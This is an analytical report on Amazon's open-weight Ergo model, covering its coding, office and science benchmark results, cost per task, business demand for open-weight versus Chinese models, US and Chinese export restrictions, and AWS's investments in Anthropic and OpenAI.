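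Ergo's lead over the American models is clearer. On AI SWE, the closest of them, Inkling 2 Small, is 14 points behind. Nemotron 3 Ultra comes last among the open-weight models on all 12 tests, although Artificial Analysis' *NVIDIA Nemotron 3 Ultra released* (2026) ranked it as the most intelligent American open-weight model in June. Amazon's test settings can't be the only reason for its low scores, since Nemotron also did very badly on the two tests that Artificial Analysis ran. A business that wanted an open-weight model for coding but had ruled out Chinese models would therefore gain a good deal from Ergo.

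### DeepSWE and AI SWE

Ergo solved 74.2% of the coding tasks in DeepSWE at the first attempt, compared with 71.3% for Opus 5.5, but it solved 65.4% in AI SWE, compared with 85.3% for Opus 5.5. Amazon ran both models on both tests, so a difference in testers can't explain why the ranking changed.

Ergo's 2.9-point lead on DeepSWE could be due to chance. If the test had 500 tasks, for example, the standard error of the difference between two such scores would be about 2.8 points, so the lead could easily disappear with a different selection of tasks. Opus's lead of nearly 20 points on AI SWE would be hard to attribute to chance even if that test had only 100 tasks.

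DeepSWE also separates strong models poorly. Eight of the 13 models scored between 67 and 78 on it, while the same eight ranged from 44 to 85 on AI SWE. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra beat the older GPT-5.5 by only two points on DeepSWE, but by 25 on AI SWE and 45 on Terminal-Bench 4.0, so it is much better at some kinds of coding. Perhaps most good models can now solve the easier tasks in DeepSWE, and few can solve the rest.

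Developers may also have trained their models on problems that resemble the public tests. Most models did worse on AI SWE than on DeepSWE. Ergo dropped by 9 points, Kimi by 19 and GLM 5.3 by 25. The two older closed models also dropped, but the three newest ones did better on AI SWE.

Opus scores about twice as much as Ergo on FrontierSWE v2 and nearly three times as much on ProgramBench. If practice on public tests were the main reason, Ergo should keep up with Opus on these public coding tests too. A better explanation is that the newest closed models have moved ahead on harder and longer tasks, and that DeepSWE has too few of these to show it. Aleinikov (2026), a cloud engineer who compared the published scores in *Amazon Ergo vs. Claude Opus 5.5*, similarly concludes that Ergo is faster and cheaper but can't replace Opus for difficult work that takes several hours.

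The results of Amazon's Ultra Long Horizon test fit this view. Ergo solved about one task in five, the best result of any open-weight model, while Fable 5.2 solved nearly three in four.

### What Amazon's private test can show

Amazon believes its held-out tasks are "the most objective measure" of how Ergo will perform for customers. They have one advantage over public tests, which anyone can download. Because the tasks never left Amazon, their answers are much less likely to end up in a model's training data, by accident or on purpose.

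Even if Amazon kept the tasks out of Ergo's training, the test could still favour Ergo. Amazon's programmers probably have habits in how they name things, organise programs and write instructions. If Amazon trained Ergo on other examples of its own work, Ergo would recognise those habits in a task it had never seen, and Kimi would not. DeSantis said in June that he hoped to use Amazon's own data to catch up with the leading models. A team can also fit a model to a private test without training on it, by running each new version on the test and keeping the one that scores best.

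Kimi scores higher than Ergo on eight of the nine public tests but lower on all three of Amazon's own tests. These results look consistent with Amazon's tests somewhat favoring its own model, but Ergo may also be better at the work Amazon does. Outsiders can't tell which explanation is right.

Amazon's role in designing FMR-Bench can't explain why Opus 5.5 beat Ergo by 20 points on AI SWE, because Amazon had little reason to favor a competitor's model. The benchmark is therefore better evidence that Ergo trails the newest closed models than that it leads Kimi.

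The third part of FMR-Bench, Code Quality, grades code against a list of criteria. Working code can still be so untidy that the next programmer struggles to change it. Ergo scored 32.1, higher than every other open-weight model, but even Fable 5.2 scored only 51.6. This result matters more to companies that maintain their software for years than to those that need a program only briefly.

Instead of relying on a seller's private test, customers can compare models on their own tasks, as Cornelißen recommends. For example, a software team could collect 50 bugs it has already fixed, restore the code to how it was before each fix, and count how many each model can fix. The team knows what a correct fix looks like, and the code is the kind it will ask the model to work on.

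### Time and cost per task

On AI SWE, Ergo took an average of 14.3 minutes per task and Kimi K3.1 Pro took 21.7. Amazon describes this as "50% faster". A reader might expect that to mean half the time, but the saving is about a third:

(21.7 − 14.3) ÷ 21.7 = 34%

The 50% refers to the rate of work. Ergo could attempt about 4.2 tasks an hour, compared with about 2.8 for Kimi.

Ergo cost $1.41 per task and Kimi $1.58, a saving of about 11%. These are averages per attempt, whether or not the attempt succeeded. Ergo also solved more of the tasks, so the difference grows if we divide by the success rate:

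| | Ergo | Kimi K3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|
| Cost per attempt | $1.41 | $1.58 |
| Tasks solved | 65.4% | 58.6% |
| Cost per solved task | $2.16 | $2.70 |
| Time per attempt | 14.3 minutes | 21.7 minutes |
| Time per solved task | 21.9 minutes | 37.0 minutes |

By this measure Ergo is 20% cheaper and takes about 40% less time. These figures spread the cost of the failures over the successes. They don't mean that a customer can solve any given task for $2.16 by trying again, because the model may fail some tasks on every attempt. They also come from Amazon's own test, which may favor Ergo. On a test like Terminal-Bench 4.0, where Kimi solves 63% of the tasks and Ergo 46%, the same costs per attempt would make Kimi cheaper per solved task, at about $2.50 compared with $3.05 for Ergo.

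Ergo's speed advantage looks smaller here than in the launch figures, where similar models generate text at less than half its speed. Part of the difference may be time spent waiting for software tests, which generating text faster doesn't reduce.

An early outside measurement suggests that Kimi may not be much slower at generating text either. はしもと (2026), in *【速報】AWSが1.1兆パラメータの怪物「Amazon Ergo」を投下！*, tried Ergo and seven other open-weight models on Bedrock within hours of the launch. Ergo produced about 290 tokens a second, including its reasoning text, and Kimi K3.1 was almost as fast. If that also holds for the Pro version, Ergo probably saved time on AI SWE by taking fewer steps or generating less text.

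With long inputs, はしもと waited about 12 seconds for Ergo's answer to begin, because the model produced no output while it was reasoning. The delay hardly matters for an agent left to work overnight, but it would annoy a customer in a support chat.

### Office work

The best evidence for Amazon's claims about office work is AutomationBench-AA, because Artificial Analysis ran it and used a private set of 657 tasks. The original test comes from Zapier, whose software connects other companies' applications. An agent does jobs from finance, sales, customer support and other departments, using simulated versions of products such as Gmail, Slack and Salesforce.

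A task might be to find overdue invoices in a spreadsheet, email a reminder to each customer, and record the reminders in the sales system. The test has objectives, such as sending each reminder, and guardrails, such as not emailing customers who have already paid. An agent that meets three of four objectives scores 75%, but breaking a guardrail reduces its score to zero.

Ergo scored 70.0, slightly above Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra and 6.4 points below Fable 5.2. This is a strong result for a cheaper model on a test that Amazon didn't control. Agents can earn partial credit, so the score doesn't mean that Ergo finished 70% of the tasks. A business would still need to check for reminders that never went out.

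The second independent test, Artificial Analysis's AA-Briefcase, imitates longer projects. Its 91 tasks belong to four business projects that each last several weeks. An agent might have to search spreadsheets, interview transcripts, emails and market research, then write a finished report. AI models grade the result against a list of requirements and compare pairs of reports on their analysis and presentation.

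Artificial Analysis turns these results into an Elo rating, the system used in chess. Ergo's rating of 1615 is above GPT-6 Astra's 1570 but 182 points below Opus 5.5's. On the usual Elo scale, a player rated 182 points lower would win about one game in four. Ergo is again second to Kimi among the open-weight models.

Ergo did worse on GDPval-AA, placing sixth of eight open-weight models, though only 2.2 points separate second place from sixth. GDPval is a set of tasks from 44 occupations, originally published by OpenAI. Fable 5.2, which beat Ergo on all the other tests, finished below Ergo and five other open-weight models here. Amazon ran the test itself, using version 1.0. Artificial Analysis now uses version 2.1 and no longer counts GDPval-AA in its overall index. The result is a reason to doubt that Ergo, which Amazon sells to offices, is unusually good at general office work, but it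 is weak evidence that Ergo is bad at it.

### Science

Ergo's weakness in science is easier to establish. Terminal-Bench Science has 70 research tasks, such as analysing data or running calculations, from fields including biology, physics and mathematics. Ergo scored 21.3, which is equivalent to completing about 15 of them, compared with 49 for Fable 5.2.

Amazon nevertheless lists this test among those on which Ergo "performs strongly". Its result is strong only compared with other open-weight models and older closed ones. Apart from Kimi, which solved 35.7% of the tasks, no other open-weight model reached 6%, and Opus 4.8 solved 9%. A drug company choosing a model to help its researchers would do far better with one of the newest closed models.

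### Ratings from outside Amazon

Artificial Analysis combines nine tests into an overall index. According to Cornelißen, Ergo scored 38 on it and Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 47, a larger gap than Amazon's coding results would suggest. This is partly because coding makes up only a quarter of the score. Office work makes up another quarter, and science and general knowledge make up the other half.

Four of the nine tests also appear in Amazon's table, so we can estimate how much each contributes to Kimi's lead:

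| Test | Weight in the index | Kimi's lead | Effect on the index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench Science | 15% | 14.4 points | 2.2 |
| Terminal-Bench 4.0 | 10% | 17.1 points | 1.7 |
| AA-Briefcase | 15% | 2.9 points after conversion from Elo | 0.4 |
| AutomationBench-AA | 5% | 3.3 points | 0.2 |

Together these account for about half of the nine-point gap, assuming Artificial Analysis got results similar to Amazon's on the two Terminal-Bench tests. The two office tests contribute very little. The rest of the gap must come from the other five tests, which include difficult physics problems, factual questions and a coding test graded on whether a project's maintainers would accept the change.

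Ergo is also at a disadvantage on some of these tests because it can't read images. In HLE-Diamond, a set of 1,000 very hard questions, 272 come with a picture, and Ergo has to answer those from the text alone.

EconoTimes' *Amazon's Ergo Tops U.S. Open-Weight Agent Rankings at 1,108* (2026) describes another rating, the Agent Arena Index, which is based on how people use the models. It combines users' experience with data on whether agents completed their tasks. On 4 December, Ergo had 1,108 points, ranking fourth among open models and 32nd overall.

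Ergo ranked first among American open-weight models, only four points ahead of Inkling 2 Small. EconoTimes' *Amazon Ergo Enters Three AI Testing Arenas With 1.1 Trillion Parameters* (2026) reported that scores were still pending on launch day, so Ergo's rating rests on at most three days of use, and this small lead could easily reverse. Inkling was better at general chat and uses only 17 billion parameters for each token, about a third as many as Ergo.

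Agent Arena provides stronger support for Amazon's claim about cost. Ergo's median cost per task was $0.28, compared with $0.47 for MiniMax-M4, previously the cheapest open model by this measure. The $0.28 figure is much lower than Amazon's $1.41, probably because people give agents many small jobs and because a few expensive tasks raise an average more than a median.

はしもと asked each model 40 questions in Japanese, twice each, on subjects such as facts, arithmetic and code. Ergo got 78 of 80 answers right and tied for third place, but it once replied entirely in Chinese and another time mixed in Korean words, a weakness the larger tests were unlikely to reveal. The test was small, and はしもと warns that a difference of one or two questions means little. Still, Amazon lists only English as Ergo's language on Hugging Face, so a company that serves customers in other languages should test it carefully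 first.

Ergo also cost about 6.6 times as much as DeepSeek V3.2 in the Japanese test, because it wrote so much while reasoning. For short questions, an older model may do nearly as well for far less money.

### The models Amazon left out

Amazon's comparison omits DeepSeek, as Cornelißen points out. This is significant because some reporters presented Ergo as an American answer to that company.

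Older results allow only a rough comparison between Ergo and DeepSeek. Willison (2026) reported in August that DeepSeek V4 Pro and GLM-5.2 both scored 53 on an earlier version of the Artificial Analysis index. Ergo beats the newer GLM 5.3 on all seven coding tests, so it may well beat DeepSeek V4 Pro too. But models with equal overall scores can differ a lot in coding, and Ergo's 38 comes from a later index with different tests, so it can't be compared directly with DeepSeek's 53.

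Amazon also left out Qwen 3.8 27B, an open-weight model that scored one point less than DeepSeek V4 Pro in August. Qwen has about a fortieth as many parameters as Ergo and runs on much cheaper hardware. A business that wants to keep its data in its own building would probably find a comparison with Qwen more useful than one with Fable 5.2.

### Which jobs Ergo suits

Amazon says engineers can give Ergo a design document and get back a working feature. The test scores support this for features of ordinary size, as long as the team has automatic tests to catch the failures. They don't support it for very long projects, because Ergo failed about four in five of Amazon's own Ultra Long Horizon tasks. Routine work across several office applications is a safer choice, because Ergo did as well as much more expensive models on an independent test of that work.

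Amazon also suggests that legal teams could use Ergo to check documents against a policy, but none of the 12 tests is specifically about legal work. Artificial Analysis has a legal test in which a model gets no credit for a task if it makes up something important, but Amazon didn't report a result for it. Until someone reports one, law firms have little reason to rely on Ergo.

For coding, many customers will face the choice Diamant described between Ergo and a model like Opus 5.5. Amazon didn't publish that model's cost per task on AI SWE, but Aleinikov gives Opus's token prices, which are four to about seven times Ergo's, depending on the type of token. If Opus used as many tokens as Ergo, it would cost between $5.64 and $9.40 per attempt.

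Over 100 tasks, a team that chose Ergo would save about $420 to $800 but have 20 more failures. Ergo would be cheaper overall if each extra failure cost less than about $21 to $40 to find and fix, which is 17 to 32 minutes of work for an engineer who costs $75 an hour.

Opus may need fewer tokens, which would shorten that time. If it needed only a fifth as many, it could cost less than Ergo per solved task, despite its much higher prices.

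## What businesses buy and why

DeSantis said customers had asked for a competitive open-weight model from a partner they trust. In the launch post, Amazon similarly wrote that customers "have told us" open weights put them in control of their AI. Amazon knows how much Bedrock's customers use each model, but it based both claims on what customers had said. Outsiders can test the claims against other companies' traffic figures, surveys and interviews. These sources show that businesses want cheaper AI and increasingly use open-weight models to get it. They offer much less evidence of how many buyers would give up a better or cheaper Chinese model for an American one.

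### Databricks' count of tokens

Databricks sells software for storing and analysing company data. It also runs Unity Gateway, a service that passes requests from a company's programs to AI models and tracks token use and cost. Databricks can therefore see which models its customers use without asking them.

Le Monde Informatique's *IA en entreprise* (2026) reports that Databricks published its first figures on 16 November, using anonymised data from more than 10,000 organisations. Open-weight models' share of tokens rose from 7.3% in July to 30.9% in early November.

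Databricks says in a note to the original chart that those percentages cover only tokens sent to models it hosts. If an insurer uses the gateway to reach Claude on Anthropic's own service, the chart leaves those tokens out, although some other charts on the same page include them. The open-weight share of all tokens businesses send through the gateway could well be lower.

Databricks also has an interest in the result and some influence over it. It sells access to open-weight models such as Kimi K3, which it advertises as offering top quality "at a fraction of the cost". In August it introduced Smart Routing, which chooses a model for each coding task. If the router gives easy tasks to a cheap open-weight model, that model's share rises even if no customer asked for open weights.

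The open-weight share had also stopped growing by November. Le Monde Informatique cites an analysis by the investor Tomasz Tunguz, who found that the share reached about 33% in September and then settled near 31%, while OpenAI was cutting its prices sharply. The timing doesn't prove that the price cuts stopped the growth. If they did, some customers had chosen open-weight models for their price and were willing to go back to closed ones.

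Databricks also tracks how many makers' models each company on the gateway has used, counting every maker the company has tried since 20 July, even once. The share that had used only one maker's models fell from 64% in July to 28% by 2 November, but this doesn't necessarily mean companies were rapidly adding suppliers. A company that used GPT daily and DeepSeek once a month would probably have counted as having one supplier in the first week and two by the end of August, without changing its habits.

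### Share of tokens and share of spending

Vercel, which hosts websites and applications for software developers, runs a similar gateway. Its figures are much higher. Vercel's *AI Gateway Production Index* (2026) puts open-weight models' share of tokens at 11% in April and 29% in June. Kitson (2026), in *Open weight models process majority of AI tokens for the first time*, reports 56% for August.

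| 2026 | Open-weight share on Databricks | Open-weight share on Vercel |
|---|---|---|
| April | – | 11% |
| June | – | 29% |
| July | 7.3% | – |
| August | – | 56% |
| September | about 33% | – |
| Early November | 30.9% | – |

Vercel's share in June was about four times Databricks' share in July, so neither company's traffic can represent the whole market. Developers who build web applications may find it easier to change models than banks that have to approve each new supplier. Neither gateway's data includes businesses that buy directly from OpenAI or Anthropic, which would make open-weight models look more popular than they are. The data also leaves out companies that run models on their own machines, which makes open-weight models look less popular than they are.

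Open-weight models had 29% of Vercel's tokens in June but less than 4% of the spending. The average prices must therefore have been very different. Dividing each group's share of spending by its share of tokens gives its price relative to the average:

closed models: 96% ÷ 71% = 1.35

open-weight models: 4% ÷ 29% = 0.14

A token from a closed model cost about ten times as much on average as one from an open-weight model. At that ratio, a company that split its tokens evenly between the two would make about 91% of its spending on closed models. Open-weight models can therefore process most of the tokens while closed models earn most of the revenue.

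Users of open-weight models may also be fairly concentrated. Constellation Research's *Open-Weight Models Are Gaining Ground in Enterprise AI* (2026) reports that only about one in eight of Vercel's enterprise gateway customers ran an open-weight model in production in June, meaning in a working product or process rather than a trial. The rest may have been experimenting, or may not have been interested.

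### Why one start-up left Claude

High costs can make a business switch AI models. *As Washington restricts Chinese AI technology* (李, 2026) reports that the Claude bill at Lindy.ai, a San Francisco start-up whose AI assistants manage email and arrange meetings, grew to exceed the combined salaries of more than two dozen employees. The company moved its work to DeepSeek-V4, and its inference costs fell by 90%. Its founder, Flo Crivello, called this "a very, very simple business decision".

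The article appeared in *Beijing Review*, a Chinese state magazine that has reason to favor stories in which a Chinese model wins. But Crivello had told the story to the American broadcaster NPR, and the magazine's other evidence also comes from American companies. DeepSeek's share of tokens on OpenRouter, a service that gives developers access to many models, rose from about 9% in January to 18% in June. Ramp, which manages spending for more than 50,000 businesses, listed DeepSeek among its fastest-growing software suppliers in June.

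Crivello explained his choice by cost, which would have been reason enough even if he didn't care about keeping data in his own building or changing the weights. A business like his might try Ergo if it were cheaper than DeepSeek for the same work, but in the small Japanese test Ergo cost several times as much as an older DeepSeek model.

Closed models can also be very cheap. Le Monde Informatique reports that GPT-6 Luna and Claude Opus 5.5 both passed 89.1% of a set of coding tasks from Databricks' own software, but Luna cost $0.05 per task and Opus $1.62. DeepSeek V4.1 and GLM 5.3 both passed 93.1%. The tasks differ from Amazon's, so these costs can't be compared with Ergo's $1.41. But a company that switched from Opus to Luna for such tasks could cut its bill by about 97% and still use a closed model. A company using a GPT model priced like Opus could save about as much without leaving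 OpenAI.

### What executives told Capgemini

The consulting firm Capgemini surveyed 500 senior executives at large companies in September 2026. According to the survey's press release, *La plupart des entreprises prévoient d’adopter une stratégie d’IA multi-modèles* (2026), 59% said their company had spent significantly more on AI over the past year than expected or budgeted.

The companies that overspent exceeded their plans by an average of 24%. If all the others had spent exactly what they planned, the average across the whole sample would have been about 14%. These figures are based on executives' own estimates, and half of those executives said their companies approve AI spending without a clear enough view of the total cost.

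Most companies that overspent didn't respond by changing models, though they had a reason to want a cheaper one. Just over half tightened control of spending, for example by cutting budgets or making projects less ambitious. Only one in five rethought their tools or processes, and that group includes companies that gave some work back to people as well as those that changed models.

More executives expected to change models in future. Over three in five thought their company would use several models within a year and choose among them by cost, ability, speed and risk. Ergo could be one of those models, but so could a cheap closed model, and the executives also expected to use those more.

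Capgemini's release says that nearly three in five companies plan to use open-weight models more. EconoTimes' *58% of Executives Asked About Model Portfolios Expect More Open-Weight AI Use* (2026) adds that only 259 of the 500 executives surveyed answered that question, so about 150 people reported such plans. Even if the 259 were a random sample, the margin of error would be about six percentage points. If they were the executives who knew most about their company's models, the figure may be too high for large companies in general.

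Capgemini sells advice on using AI and used the survey to promote its own measure of whether AI spending pays off, so it has a reason to emphasise rising costs and confusion about them. Its finding about hidden costs is still plausible. Only a third of the executives could confidently estimate indirect costs such as supervising AI and redoing its work. If a company switches to a cheaper model that makes more mistakes, the saving appears on its AI bill at once, but the extra hours spent on corrections are spread across its staff.

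Lower prices may not reduce a company's AI bill either. Estrada (2026), in *McKinsey*, reports the consulting firm's view that savings per token aren't reaching companies' profits. If a company halves its price per token but gives its agents three times as much work, its bill rises by 50%. The extra spending can be worthwhile if the work is useful, and it would benefit AWS, but it would disappoint a finance director who switched to Ergo to cut spending.

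### Deloitte and Presidio

Millward spoke to consultants at Deloitte and Presidio for the trade magazine CRN. The consultants see many customers' plans, but both firms are AWS partners that earn money by helping businesses use AWS, so they had little to gain from criticising its new model. The consultants did not name any client that had asked for something like Ergo.

Jangareddy of Deloitte expects token prices to fall eventually, but thinks the price of the chips that run AI models will fall more slowly. A client who agrees might prefer to use a smaller model, which needs less computing for each job, instead of waiting for prices to drop. Deloitte also says its new open-model practice gives clients more control over their data and security, which is closer to the demand Amazon described.

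Presidio's laptop trial with about 50 heavy users does little to support Amazon's claim, because Ergo takes up 626 GB, which is too big for a laptop. The largest models Presidio has been testing have 100 billion parameters. In the four-bit format, a model that size would take up about 53 GB, which an expensive laptop can hold.

If the trial succeeds, Presidio may buy fewer tokens from Bedrock. Gurunathan also expects small models to become more important on devices outside data centres.

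### American restrictions on Chinese AI

As of early December 2026, private American companies could still use most Chinese open-weight models. The crackdown that Euronews mentioned in its report on Ergo had mainly affected the government's purchases.

The government had considered going further. An official panel approved putting DeepSeek and more than 100 other Chinese firms on the Entity List, which restricts Americans' dealings with the companies on it. *US holds off blacklisting DeepSeek and 100-plus Chinese firms* (Stan, 2026) reported in June that the Trump administration had held off to avoid friction with Beijing. A month later, *The U.S. May Not Ban Chinese AI* (2026) reported that officials were looking for ways to discourage businesses from using Chinese models without banning them, such as security warnings and limits on what the government buys.

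On 19 October the Department of Homeland Security ordered federal civilian agencies to remove DeepSeek's products and stop buying them. According to 李, the order also covers related services from other companies. The regulatory worry DeSantis raised is therefore real for a software firm that sells an agency a tool built on DeepSeek, and Ergo could help. A furniture chain with no government customers can ignore the order, though it may worry that a wider one will follow.

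One of the department's reasons was that sensitive information could reach China. That objection applies more strongly to DeepSeek's own app than to its weights. A business can use Moonshot's Kimi K3 through Databricks, an American company that promises not to retain the data, without sending Moonshot any prompts. The only remaining worry is that misbehaviour could be hidden in the weights.

In November the administration also restricted remote access to advanced American chips, according to ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (2026). The rule doesn't stop American businesses from using Chinese models, but future Chinese models could be worse or arrive later if their developers were relying on rented American chips to train them.

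Some American companies want fewer restrictions on open-weight models. In July, 179 technology founders and companies represented by the Little Tech Association asked the White House to preserve access to these models, including foreign ones. They feared having to depend on a few dominant suppliers, and some of them might consider Amazon one.

### China's own controls

Chinese open-weight models could also become harder to get under the export controls on 23 AI technologies that China proposed on 16 October 2026. AsiaOne (2026) reports in *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* that the draft exempts technology already public through open-source releases and would give future open-source exports a simpler licensing process.

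The next Kimi might still need a licence, and its users couldn't be sure when or whether Moonshot would get one. This partly supports DeSantis's point about continuity of supply, but the exemption and the simpler licences suggest that China does not want to end open releases.

Beijing could also retaliate. After the DeepSeek order, China's commerce ministry promised to take "all necessary measures" against actions that caused substantive harm to its interests, according to *China vows to firmly protect firms' rights amid US DeepSeek ban* (Zhang, 2026) in the state-run *Global Times*. The ministry didn't say that these would include withholding AI models.

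### The American models businesses already had

Before Ergo, a business that wanted an American open-weight model could choose OpenAI's gpt-oss models, Google's Gemma, Meta's Llama and Muse Spark Open, Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Ultra or Thinking Machines Lab's Inkling 2 Small. Several of these are far smaller than Ergo and easier to run.

Businesses seem to have preferred Chinese open-weight models. Databricks' breakdown of open-weight traffic by maker shows only Zhipu (the company behind GLM), DeepSeek and Moonshot separately, and groups the rest as "other". On Vercel in June, DeepSeek had 22.6% of all tokens, which was more than three-quarters of the open-weight total.

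This fits DeSantis's claim that the American models weren't good enough, since customers who would have liked one may have settled for DeepSeek. It fits equally well with most customers not caring where a model comes from, as long as it works and costs little. The DeepSeek order is a weak test, because nervous companies might have started to leave Chinese models after 19 October. Databricks' open-weight share was still about 31% two weeks later, but that is a short time to replace a model, and some customers could have moved from DeepSeek to Gemma without changing the total.

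Ergo's usage will be a better test of demand for an American model. If most of its tokens come from workloads that previously ran on the American models Llama and gpt-oss, and few from those that ran on the Chinese models GLM, DeepSeek and Kimi, that demand was probably real but small.

### Ergo's first days

There was almost no evidence of demand for Ergo by 4 December. No download figures or named outside customers seem to have appeared in its first days, and Databricks' latest usage data ended a month before the launch. Six other companies had begun to host the model, which shows that they expected some demand. They may have added it before finding any, because adding a popular new model costs a host fairly little.

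Even a large number of downloads would be hard to interpret. A researcher who downloads the model but never runs it counts the same as a bank that installs it for 5,000 programmers, and one company's automated system may download the files many times. Businesses that use Ergo through Bedrock aren't counted because they don't download it.

Large companies usually test a new model on their own work and check its security and licence before they rely on it. Lindy.ai, a small company with a very large bill to cut, may have taken up to three months to move to DeepSeek-V4, which came out in April. A bank would probably need longer. Figures for the spring of 2027 would be much more informative about Ergo, especially if they showed how many customers were still using it after their first trial.

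## Amazon's spending, partners and other products for AI agents

AWS was growing fast before it began selling Ergo. For the third quarter of 2026, Amazon (2026) reported AWS sales of $46.0 billion, up 39.3% from a year earlier, and AWS operating profit of $17.8 billion. AWS brought in less than a quarter of Amazon's total sales but 63% of its operating profit.

Ergo would have to be extremely popular to change those figures by itself. AWS's sales were running at $184 billion a year. If a typical coding task costs 56 cents on Bedrock, as in the earlier pricing example, customers would have to give Ergo about nine million tasks a day to add 1%, or $1.84 billion a year. Any large benefit to Amazon is more likely to come from Ergo's effect on the rest of its business.

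### What Amazon spends and earns on AI

Amazon expects its capital spending, on long-lasting things such as data centres and chips, to reach about $220 billion in 2026. In February it had planned to spend $200 billion this year, and it spent $128 billion in 2025 (D'Innocenzio, 2026, *Amazon offers cautious view after disappointing 3Q results*). The $220 billion includes spending on robots and satellites, but most of it is for AWS.

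This is more than Amazon's operations bring in. In the 12 months to September, they generated $168.3 billion in cash, while Amazon spent about $211 billion on property and equipment, leaving a gap of $42.4 billion. A year earlier, it had $14.8 billion left over. Its shares fell 7% in late trading after it published the results, so Herrera has good reason to think Amazon wanted to reassure investors.

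Jassy's main answer to investors in October was that customers had already ordered the capacity. *现金流“烧穿了”！亚马逊电话会* (鲍, 2026) puts AWS's backlog of contracted but undelivered work at $578 billion. Jassy also said that AWS was installing an AI chip about every 14 seconds, or some 2.3 million a year, and that customers were taking the capacity almost as quickly. In late 2026, then, AWS was limited more by its supply of chips than by customer demand.

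Amazon doesn't publish Bedrock's revenue. *Amazon Q3 Earnings* (Millward, 2026) reports that Jassy called Bedrock the fastest-growing multibillion-dollar service in AWS's history and thinks it could become as large as EC2, AWS's core computer rental service. Bedrock's token volume grew nearly 17-fold in a year, while Fortune 500 companies' spending on it grew nearly sevenfold. The two figures cover different groups of customers, but if total spending had also grown sevenfold, AWS would have been earning about 60% less per token than a year before. That would fit a shift towards cheaper models like Ergo.

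Trainium's income is also hard to isolate, because Amazon combines it with income from its other chips. In July, Amazon (2026) said that its chip business had passed $25 billion a year. That figure includes Graviton, a general-purpose processor that does much of AWS's ordinary computing. AWS's AI business had also passed $25 billion a year, about 15% of AWS's sales at the time. Adding the two figures would probably double-count what companies pay to rent Trainium chips for AI.

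Orders for Trainium are much larger than its current income. By the spring, customers had committed to spend more than $225 billion on Trainium and had reserved nearly all of Trainium3, according to MarketBeat's *Amazon.com Q1 2026 Earnings Call Transcript* (2026).

### The deals with Anthropic and OpenAI

Two customers probably account for most of those orders. In April 2026, GeekWire described Amazon as "running the same playbook" with Anthropic and OpenAI. Amazon invests in each company, and each promises to spend a larger sum on AWS. EconoTimes' *Anthropic S-1 Shows Google’s $10 Billion Option* (2026) gives more recent terms for Anthropic, taken from Anthropic's IPO filing and Amazon's accounts. The Trainium figures come from Amazon's first-quarter results (2026).

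| | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon's investment | $18 billion by June 2026, with another $15 billion available | $50 billion |
| Spending promised to AWS | At least $110 billion from May 2026 to April 2036 | $100 billion |
| Trainium capacity | Up to 5 gigawatts | About 2 gigawatts, starting in 2027 |
| Models added to Bedrock in autumn 2026 | Claude Fable 5.1, Opus 5.5, Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5 | GPT-6 Astra, Sol and Luna, and GPT-6.1 Sol |

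A gigawatt is roughly the output of a large nuclear reactor. Data-centre companies measure big deals in gigawatts because electricity often limits how many chips they can run.

Amazon does not seem to have paid OpenAI the full $50 billion at once. Its accounts show $39.8 billion of acquisitions and private investments in the first half of 2026, $10 billion of which went to Anthropic. Unless some of the money appears elsewhere in the accounts, Amazon had paid OpenAI at most about $30 billion in cash by the end of June.

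Sean (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds*, reports that Anthropic owes Amazon $110 billion whether or not it uses the capacity, although it pays only as Amazon delivers that capacity. Anthropic has also committed $121.3 billion to Google and $44.9 billion to Microsoft, so Amazon isn't its largest supplier by this measure.

Some of what Anthropic spends on AWS is, in effect, money that Amazon invested in it. If Amazon invests the remaining $15 billion, it will have put in $33 billion, equal to 30% of what Anthropic has promised to spend on AWS. The arrangement works well for Amazon as long as Anthropic keeps growing, but if Anthropic ran into trouble, Amazon could lose a major customer and much of its investment at the same time.

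So far the investment has been very profitable on paper. Amazon reported $53.4 billion of non-operating income in the second quarter of 2026, mainly from its stake in Anthropic. That is more than three times AWS's operating profit for the quarter. But it mostly reflects a higher estimate of the stake's value, and Amazon can't use it to pay for a data centre unless it sells some of the stake or borrows against it. *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (Rijo, 2026) reports that Amazon caps its stake at 12%, so it is an important investor but doesn't control Anthropic.

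Amazon also earns money from Claude's customers. In April, Anthropic said that more than 100,000 customers were running Claude on Bedrock and that Anthropic was using over a million Trainium2 chips to train and serve its models. Sales through cloud companies' marketplaces made up 48% of Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026, or about $7.8 billion, though Amazon's marketplace accounted for only part of that.

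### Competing with partners

Suppose a bank uses Opus 5.5 through Bedrock to fix a bug for $5, and Ergo can do the same job for $1. If the bank switches, AWS keeps the whole dollar but loses its share of the $5. The public accounts don't show how large that share is, but if it is more than 20%, AWS's revenue from the job falls. Amazon also owns part of Anthropic, so it bears a small part of any profit Anthropic loses.

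Amazon gains more clearly when Ergo brings AWS work it didn't already have. If the bank had been using DeepSeek through another cloud company, or leaving minor bugs unfixed because $5 was too much to pay, the whole dollar is new income for AWS. Amazon therefore has a reason to aim Ergo at routine work and at users of Chinese models, and to leave the hardest jobs to Claude and GPT. DeSantis presented the model in much the same way.

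The contracts also make competition less risky for Amazon. Anthropic owes at least $110 billion even if customers move some of Claude's easier work to Ergo. To reduce the contract's value much, Ergo would have to hurt Anthropic badly enough to threaten its ability to pay, and the test results contain no evidence of that.

Anthropic is used to this sort of relationship. Its filing lists Amazon, Google and Microsoft as both business partners and competitors, according to EconoTimes. Google makes Gemini, a direct rival to Claude, yet Anthropic has promised Google more money than it has promised Amazon.

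Jassy seems to expect businesses to spread their work across many models. Five weeks before Ergo's launch, he predicted that within two to three years, six to eight models would each be able to handle at least 95% of workloads, and would differ in areas such as coding, speed and cost. If he is right, model makers will find it hard to charge high prices, and a marketplace that sells all the models will be in a strong position. Jassy runs such a marketplace, so the forecast serves his interests, but Amazon does act on it. In the quarter when Abbeel's team was preparing Ergo, AWS added the Chinese models Kimi K3 and GLM 5.3 to Bedrock.

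Amazon treats chips similarly. Herrera says Amazon is "playing both sides", because it promotes Trainium as an alternative to Nvidia's chips while boasting that it hosts the largest clusters of Nvidia chips. Amazon installed 2.1 million AI chips in the year to spring 2026, more than half of them Trainium, but it has also announced plans to deploy over a million Nvidia chips, starting in 2026. Customers whose software depends on Nvidia's CUDA can stay with AWS, and Amazon can try to move them to Trainium later.

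### How a free model could earn money

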